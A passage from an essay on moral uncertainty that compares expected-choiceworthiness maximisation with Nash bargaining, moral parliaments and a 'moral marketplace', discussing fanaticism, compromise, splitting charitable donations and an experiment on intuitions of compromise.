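The Nash solution gives a similar result in Gustafsson's case. With two options, it selects the partisan one with 60% probability, for an expected score of 3.64 on each theory, which is better than 3.4 but still below 4. Gustafsson argues that every rule without intertheoretic comparisons faces this small-worlds problem. When two theories disagree about two options, such a rule can rely only on the credences, so it seems that it must favour the more credible theory.

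Newberry and Ord describe the problem as a dilemma for their parliament. If it handles narrow decisions separately, it may choose a sequence that every theory ranks below another available one, but if it handles all of life's decisions together, it gives little practical guidance. They link this to the choice between narrow normalisation, which measures spread over the options at hand, and broad normalisation, which measures it over a much wider set. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise note that normalised MEC has a problem of small worlds, citing unpublished work by Lloyd.

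These replies weaken the 2019 contrast but don't remove it. If Jenny measures each theory's range over all four combinations, the range is 20 for both, so the exchange rate is one to one. She can then make the two choices separately and still get the trade. Normalised MEC needs the large description only once, to set the exchange rate. The Nash solution also implies an exchange rate, but Jenny would have to solve the whole bargain to find it, and if the solution were a lottery, its options would tie at that rate.

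Broad normalisation also has difficulties. Gustafsson notes that total utilitarianism has no best possible option, because one can always imagine a happier world, so the range over all possible options is undefined. He adds that variance can be undefined for the same reason unless one weights the possible options by probability, and he finds the proposed weights implausible. Normalised MEC is easier to divide into small decisions only if its proponents can say which wider set of options to use.

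### Fanaticism and the insects

Heiyau, another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's characters, is sympathetic to the view that species doesn't matter morally, but she is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. Then she reads that about $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. (The 2019 text puts the difference at 11 or 12 orders of magnitude, but it is nearer nine, which doesn't affect the argument.) A one-in-a-million chance that insects matter is enough for their numbers to outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation. Heiyau therefore devotes almost all her time and money to insects, though she is still almost certain that the work is worthless.

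*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with smaller numbers. A firefighting robot can enter one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the left-hand room contains four people. Utilitarianism, with 99% credence, scores the left room at −1 and the right room at −2. A duty-based theory, with 1% credence, scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. Under MEC the left room averages −100.99 and the right room −11.98, so the robot enters the right room, even though only the theory with 1% credence ranks it higher. Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is fanatical to the greatest degree their definition allows.

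If the disagreement point is anti-utopia, the Nash solution would send the robot to the left room with 99% probability. In this standard two-option problem, the option preferred under a theory with 1% credence has a 1% chance of being chosen, however large the numbers are under that theory.

With other disagreement points, a theory with very little credence can sometimes win outright. Let theory 1 be the majority theory, which favours option $a_1$, and let theory 2 be the minority theory, which favours $a_2$. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution is $a_2$ for certain when

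$$\frac{p_2}{p_1}>\frac{u_1(a_1)-u_1(a_2)}{u_1(a_2)-d_1}\times\frac{u_2(a_2)-d_2}{u_2(a_2)-u_2(a_1)}.$$

The first fraction is theory 1's loss if $a_2$ is chosen, divided by its remaining gain over disagreement. The second is theory 2's gain from $a_2$ over disagreement, divided by its gain from $a_2$ over the other option. If theory 2 has 1% credence, the left-hand side is 1/99. If disagreement is also exactly as bad for theory 2 as losing, the second fraction is 1. Theory 2 then wins outright only if, on theory 1, the drop from $a_2$ to disagreement is more than 99 times the difference between the two options.

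Heiyau's case doesn't meet this condition if disagreement means doing nothing. On the theory she is almost certain of, helping insects is worthless, so doing nothing is just as good and there is no further drop. The diner is less well protected. Suppose her credence in the strict theory falls to 1%, and disagreement again means going without dinner. On the strict theory, that scores 0.9, while meat scores 0 and the vegetarian dish scores 1, so the second fraction is 0.1. The strict theory then wins outright if, on the permissive theory, going hungry is more than 9.9 times as bad as missing the slightly nicer dish. This is easy to believe, so anyone who wants the bargain to resist fanaticism has a reason not to use doing nothing as the disagreement point.

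A theory with little credence can also gain influence when Jenny bundles her decisions. Suppose she has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in common sense. In a separate bargain over the killing, with anti-utopia as the disagreement point, she would have a 1% chance of letting the two die. In the bundled bargain the chance is 20%, because the delegate for common sense gives up the donation entirely and uses all her influence to prevent the killing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that this may be a merit, since someone almost certain of consequentialism might reasonably hesitate to kill for a slightly greater good. The influence is also limited, since multiplying all of common sense's numbers by a million leaves the chance at 20%.

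Under normalised MEC, Jenny should kill, since 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 19. With range normalisation, a theory with 1% credence can decide a choice only if the difference between the options, according to the majority theory, is less than a 99th of that theory's range. The Nash solution's resistance to fanaticism is therefore an advantage over MEC with a real exchange rate, but hardly an advantage over normalised MEC. So if the 2019 verdict favours normalised MEC, concerns about fanaticism give little reason to resist that verdict.

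Heiyau's doubt raises a further difficulty, because whether insects can feel is arguably a question of fact. Suppose she is certain of a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that insects are sentient. There is no other theory to bargain with, and the model requires this one to follow expected utility theory, so she should still devote herself to insects. The bargain limits fanaticism only when the doubt is about morality. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also give clearer examples of moral doubt, such as someone who permanently gives up holidays because of a slight chance that taking one is as bad as walking past a drowning child.

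### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Defenders of MEC can say that fanaticism is a problem for other theories too. Expected utility theory also seems to require people to hand their wallets to a stranger who promises a reward large enough to make up for the tiny chance that he is telling the truth. In their book defending MEC, MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord argue that whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too.

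Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. One common proposal is to limit how good or bad anything can be. But someone unsure about morality will have some credence in theories with no limit, such as total utilitarianism, and even a little credence is enough to produce fanaticism. Another proposal is to ignore possibilities that one knows to be false. Baker replies that a person may know the stranger is lying without knowing that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Theories with infinite stakes are a worse problem for MEC, since its averages may be undefined. The Nash bargain can't include them at all, because the model assumes that the scores of the available options are bounded.

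A stronger defence of MEC is that the alternatives to fanaticism are also hard to accept. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by Nick Beckstead, which Beckstead and Thomas develop in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* into a choice between three unattractive positions. The argument starts with a good outcome that is certain. Reducing its probability by 1% while making the outcome enormously better looks like an improvement. After 1,375 such steps, the probability is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better than the starting point, then a tiny chance of something astronomically good is better than the original certainty.

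Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts this conclusion "reckless". They call someone who rejects one of the steps "timid", because she would pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining possibility is to accept every step but reject the conclusion, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that an option better than B is also better than anything B improves on.

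In two-option problems, the Nash solution looks timid. If credence in a theory falls from 1% to 0.9%, the chance of choosing its preferred option also falls, and no increase in the theory's stakes can make up the difference. A proponent of bargaining can reply that "an increase in the theory's stakes" means nothing without a common scale, so there is no larger gain to pass up. This reply works only if there are no intertheoretic comparisons. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hold that for any theory there is another with the same rankings and a thousand times the stakes. If they are right, someone could move all her credence from the milder version to the stronger one and bargaining would still lead to the same recommendation.

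Newberry and Ord think their parliament gives up transitivity, and they say this is almost necessary to avoid fanaticism. The Nash solution has a milder form of the same problem. In Cotton-Barratt's LessWrong example, three equally credible theories rank A, B and C in ways that produce a cycle. With anti-utopia again as the disagreement point, the bargain in a choice between A and B gives A a probability of two thirds. It favours B over C, and C over A, by the same margin.

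## Compromise, coin flips and other designs for the parliament

Much of the appeal of a moral parliament lies in the hope that it will find compromises. Someone torn between two causes often feels that she should give something to each, and MEC seldom supports her. The Nash solution often does. A logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises, so the option with the highest Nash product also has the highest value of

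$$\sum_i p_i\,\log\bigl(u_i(a)-d_i\bigr).$$

The Nash solution uses MEC's weighted average but replaces each theory's score with the logarithm of its gain. A logarithm grows more slowly as the gain rises, so raising a gain from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising it from 2 to 4. An option that does moderately well on both theories therefore tends to beat one that does very well on one and badly on the other. Economists use the same curve to describe people who dislike gambling with their money, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the corresponding feature here moral risk aversion.

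Their example has two equally credible theories and two equally likely states of the world. Option b scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second, whichever state obtains. Option a has the same scores in the first state, but in the second state they swap, so that it scores 1 on the first theory and 2 on the second. If the numbers share a scale, both options average 1.5 and MEC is indifferent. With a disagreement point of zero on both theories, a has a Nash product of $\sqrt{1.5\times1.5}=1.5$, and b has a product of $\sqrt{2\times1}\approx1.41$, so the Nash solution favours a. (The 2019 text gives the products as about 0.58 and 0.5, but these are their base-2 logarithms. The ranking is the same.)

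Option a is safe in a peculiar sense, since both options give an even chance of scoring 2 or 1 on the true theory. Under b, the score depends only on which theory is true, while under a it also depends on the state of the world. A third option that scored 1.5 on both theories in both states would involve no risk, yet its product would also be 1.5. The Nash solution therefore penalises risk from moral uncertainty but not from factual uncertainty.

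### James and the weighted coin

James has a fixed sum to give away and is torn between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. On one theory, animal suffering counts for little and the poverty charity does far more good. On the other, the reverse is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that many people in this position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money.

MEC can recommend a split if the second half of the donation would do less good than the first at the same charity. But a private donor's gift is usually too small to change a charity's effectiveness much. If each theory's score rises at a constant rate with the money given to its favoured charity, the average also changes at a constant rate as money moves from one charity to the other. MEC then recommends giving everything to one charity, unless all the splits tie.

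The Nash solution recommends a split even then. Suppose James has $1,000 and 70% credence in the theory that favours the poverty charity. With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, the calculation is the same as for the diner's two dishes, so each charity's share equals the credence in the theory that favours it. James should therefore give $700 to fight poverty and $300 to help animals, for gains of 0.7 and 0.3.

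But the same calculation also supports a gamble. James could draw lots, with a 70% chance that the whole $1,000 goes to the poverty charity and a 30% chance that it goes to the animal charity. Each theory values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their chances, so the gains are again 0.7 and 0.3, and the Nash solution ranks the draw level with the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to draw lots for the whole sum. If they are right, the Nash solution recommends splitting for a reason other than the donors' own. They conclude that MEC handles the case better. Either the scores don't rise in a straight line, in which case MEC can recommend a split too, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one charity, even if people initially feel that it is.

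They consider the defence that if thousands of donors each drew lots, the total would be divided in about the right proportions anyway. They reply that this uses an answer about moral uncertainty to solve a problem of coordination between donors, and that one should first settle what a single donor ought to do. Lloyd says he isn't sure he shares the intuition against the draw.

One could try to repair the rule by taking the logarithm of each possible result before averaging over the facts. The draw would then be much worse than the split, because each theory risks gaining nothing. But suppose one option gives both theories an even chance of gaining 1 or 9, and another gives both a certain gain of 4. Both theories prefer the gamble, which averages 5, but the repaired rule would choose the certain 4, since the logarithms of 1 and 9 average to the logarithm of 3. The repair is not worth making,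 because a rule that overrides a preference both theories share hardly counts as bargaining.

The objection removes only the Nash solution's supposed advantage in explaining why donors split, because MEC also treats a split and a draw alike when scores rise linearly. The Nash solution's own oddity is that it can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results, as it did with the diner's two dishes. If James has equal credence in the two theories, giving everything to either charity has a product of zero, while tossing a fair coin between them has a product of 0.5.

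This breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. For James, the two charities tie. Mixing each of them half and half with the poverty charity gives the poverty charity for certain and the coin toss, respectively. These should therefore tie as well, but the coin toss ranks higher. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from MEC must break one of the axioms. The violation does prove that the Nash solution isn't just MEC with a particular exchange rate.

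### Voting as if by lottery

Newberry and Ord also think MEC is bad at compromise. They describe two options, each excellent on one theory and "barely conscionable" on the other, and suggest almost anything in between would be more appropriate. MEC never chooses some of these intermediate options. For example, if the extremes score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two theories and a compromise scores (0.4, 0.4), one of the extremes has a higher weighted average than the compromise, whatever the credences and the exchange rate.

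Newberry and Ord's parliament is nearly the same as the one in Bostrom's 2009 post. Delegates bargain as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord say that Bostrom had the idea in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Their paper mainly adds a name for the voting rule, proportional chances voting, and a comparison with the alternatives.

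This parliament probably wouldn't choose the compromise at (0.4, 0.4). With 50 delegates on each side, each party expects 0.5 from the lottery if there is no deal, so neither would accept 0.4. With any other split of seats, at least one party would still do better by refusing. The Nash solution excludes the same compromise, because a coin toss between the extremes is better on both theories. Neither model supports poor compromises like this one unless some theory is averse to gambling, which the Nash model doesn't allow.

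Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her parliament has 40 delegates for a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30 for one that also counts vertebrates, 10 for one that counts all animals, and 20 for a view that forbids eating pork. The "my favourite theory" approach recommends the pie. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

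But the curry seems a likely result only if the delegates can trade votes across several decisions. With only one dinner to decide, nobody can offer the 40 human-centred delegates a reason to accept the curry, because they rank it last and already expect a 40% chance of the pie. The 30 vertebrate delegates prefer the linguine, because on their view clams hardly matter. If the anti-pork delegates, who can accept either alternative, vote for the curry, the pie wins by 40 votes to 30 and 30, although 60 delegates think it wrong. A deal on the linguine might prevent this, if Kira likes it almost as much as the pie.

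Newberry and Ord themselves stress the drawback that the parliament's choices can go round in a circle. In Cotton-Barratt's example of three equally credible theories, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Someone who would pay a little for each improvement could swap C for B, B for A and A for C, ending up with the option she started with and less money.

### A market in moral influence

Michael Plant, a philosopher who works on how to compare charities, wanted a more direct justification for splitting donations. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), he asks the reader to imagine dividing herself into agents, each committed to one moral theory, and giving each agent a share of her money and time equal to her credence in its theory. The agents can spend their shares separately or make deals. If they have nothing to trade, the result is a split. Plant thinks many donors already have this in mind,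 and points to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who advocated putting significant resources behind each worldview he found plausible.

Lloyd independently developed a similar idea in the same year, which treats theories as property owners. In one of his cases, Kathleen must decide about both her career and her donations. One theory places most value on her doing climate research, and the other on her giving money to global health. The global health theory can sell some of its share of her working hours to the climate theory, which pays with its money and wages. Lloyd avoids the Nash solution so that his model can include theories that don't obey expected utility theory.

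Plant and Lloyd then wrote the 2025 paper with Patrick Kaczmarek, calling their approach the Moral Marketplace Theory. They bring back the Nash solution but change the disagreement point to the outcome in which each theory's share is spent as that theory recommends. Because credences already determine the shares, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric version of the solution, without credences as exponents.

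Their procreation case shows why the theories need to make deals. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and in anti-natalism, which holds that creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If $f$, $c$ and $m$ are the shares of her money that go to each, the scores are

$$CW_1=10f-10c+3m,\qquad CW_2=-10f+10c+3m.$$

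Without a deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception. The effects cancel out, and both theories score the result at zero. Since the disagreement scores are zero, the Nash product is

$$CW_1\times CW_2=9m^2-100(f-c)^2,$$

which is highest when $m=1$ and the other two shares are zero. All the money goes to bed nets, for a score of 3 on both theories.

With these numbers on a common scale, MEC gives the same answer, because the average score is $3m$. The rules give different answers when the credences are unequal. If Jane has 70% credence in total utilitarianism, MEC puts all the money into fertility. The marketplace starts from a 70–30 split, which scores 4 and −4, and the same calculation gives about 34% to fertility and 66% to bed nets. Both theories prefer this to spending their shares separately, and no money goes to programmes that counteract each other.

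James's theories have nothing to trade, so he gives $700 and $300 as before. He could still draw lots without making either theory worse off, but neither would gain from it, so the split is the default. This default also protects a theory that is cautious about gambles. Lloyd's donor has 60% credence in a cautious theory about global health. That theory gets 60% of the money in the marketplace, but it got less in the bargain with anti-utopia or random dictator.

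The approach also limits how much morality can demand. Plant imagines someone with 10% credence in Singer's view of what the well-off owe the poor. MEC pushes her towards giving almost everything, because so much is at stake if Singer is right. In Plant's version, she gives roughly 10%, or somewhat more if common-sense morality also recommends some giving.

### Choices that nobody can split

Unlike money and time, many choices can't be divided. Kaczmarek and two colleagues imagine someone who could stop a runaway trolley from killing two people by pushing a man called George in front of it. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. They suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding the matter equals her credence in it. The theories may make deals before the draw, but here they have nothing to trade, so George has a 10% chance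 of being pushed. One of the three finds this plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

They therefore offer a second version, in which the theories bargain as if the lottery were real, but the person then takes whichever option has the greatest chance of being chosen, so she leaves George alone. This is essentially how Newberry and Ord's parliament settles its final vote. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend this step by arguing that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a definite plan. The same step could be added to the original Nash model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still count that model's tendency to randomise as a worry in the 2024 version of their paper.

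The drawback of removing the lottery is that, in a choice between two options with nothing to trade, the option backed by the most credence always wins. The diner with 60% credence in the permissive view should then eat the meat, however wrong that is on the strict view, just as she should under my favourite theory. Plant tries to avoid this by letting the theories trade over time. In his version, the person skips the meat and later does more charity work, which is favoured by the theory that gave way on the meat. This works only if there is a later decision to trade.

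A deeper objection is that Kaczmarek and colleagues assume what they set out to explain. They want to explain why someone with 60% credence in a theory should devote 60% of her resources to it, but they give the theory 60% of her resources at the start. They acknowledge that their account "builds in" this response. The comparison with markets doesn't justify it, because a market needs an initial distribution of property, and the way a market works doesn't establish that this distribution is fair. Credences may be the only obvious basis for dividing things between theories, but that doesn't settle whether they should determine shares of money, bargaining power or weights in an average.

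The intuition that proportional splits are right is also less reliable than it seems. Lloyd notes that people divide things in the same way when they are unsure about facts. For example, savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money in bonds, while savers offered the opposite mix often put four fifths in stocks. He regards this as irrational, but reports that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better. This is some evidence for proportional splits, though its strength depends heavily on whether one shares the intuition.

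### An experiment on compromise

Both sides appeal to intuitions about compromise, and psychologists have begun to test them. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to pick the "best compromise" from three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, and another would cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Other scenarios used waiting times, travel times or years of life.

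The four conditions had 102 participants each and differed in the charts participants saw. One chart showed the sum as an area, and another showed the product as a volume.

| Charts shown | Chose the option with the highest product | Chose the option with the highest sum | Chose the shared favourite where the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
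| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

Far more answers matched the product than the sum in every condition, even when the only chart was the one designed to illustrate the sum. The results without charts are weaker evidence because, where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers matched it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a sum that penalises inequality, and with the rule of helping the worst-off group most. People preferred the product to both where the rules disagreed, so a simple taste for equality probably doesn't explain the result.

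The experiment is good evidence that the Nash product matches what people mean by a compromise between groups, but much weaker evidence about moral uncertainty. Ignoring a group of people can wrong them in a way that ignoring a moral theory can't. The groups' gains also come in common units such as dollars, so participants never faced the problem of comparing theories. And participants were asked for the best compromise rather than what someone ought to do. A person might identify the best compromise and still think that compromising is a mistake.

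Participants also didn't have the option of a lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that people like compromises. They object that the Nash solution treats a coin toss as an equally good compromise, but they base their claim that donors would disagree on their own impression. An experiment could test that claim by letting people in James's position choose between splitting the money and tossing a coin. Even if people clearly preferred splitting, they might be making the same kind of mistake that savers make with their funds.

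### Bargaining without votes

Credences determine each theory's weight in the Nash model, as they determined its number of delegates in Bostrom's parliament, and theories can still concede what matters less to them in return for what matters more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting, so their model doesn't need delegates who falsely believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, and a majority can't be defeated by splitting its votes between similar options.

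But voting was also useful because it determined what happens if the delegates can't agree. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, each party would then vote for its favourite option and expect a chance of winning equal to its share of the seats. This is the random dictator point, and the voting rule supplies it automatically. In the marketplace, property determines what happens without agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use neither votes nor property, so they have to choose the disagreement point separately.
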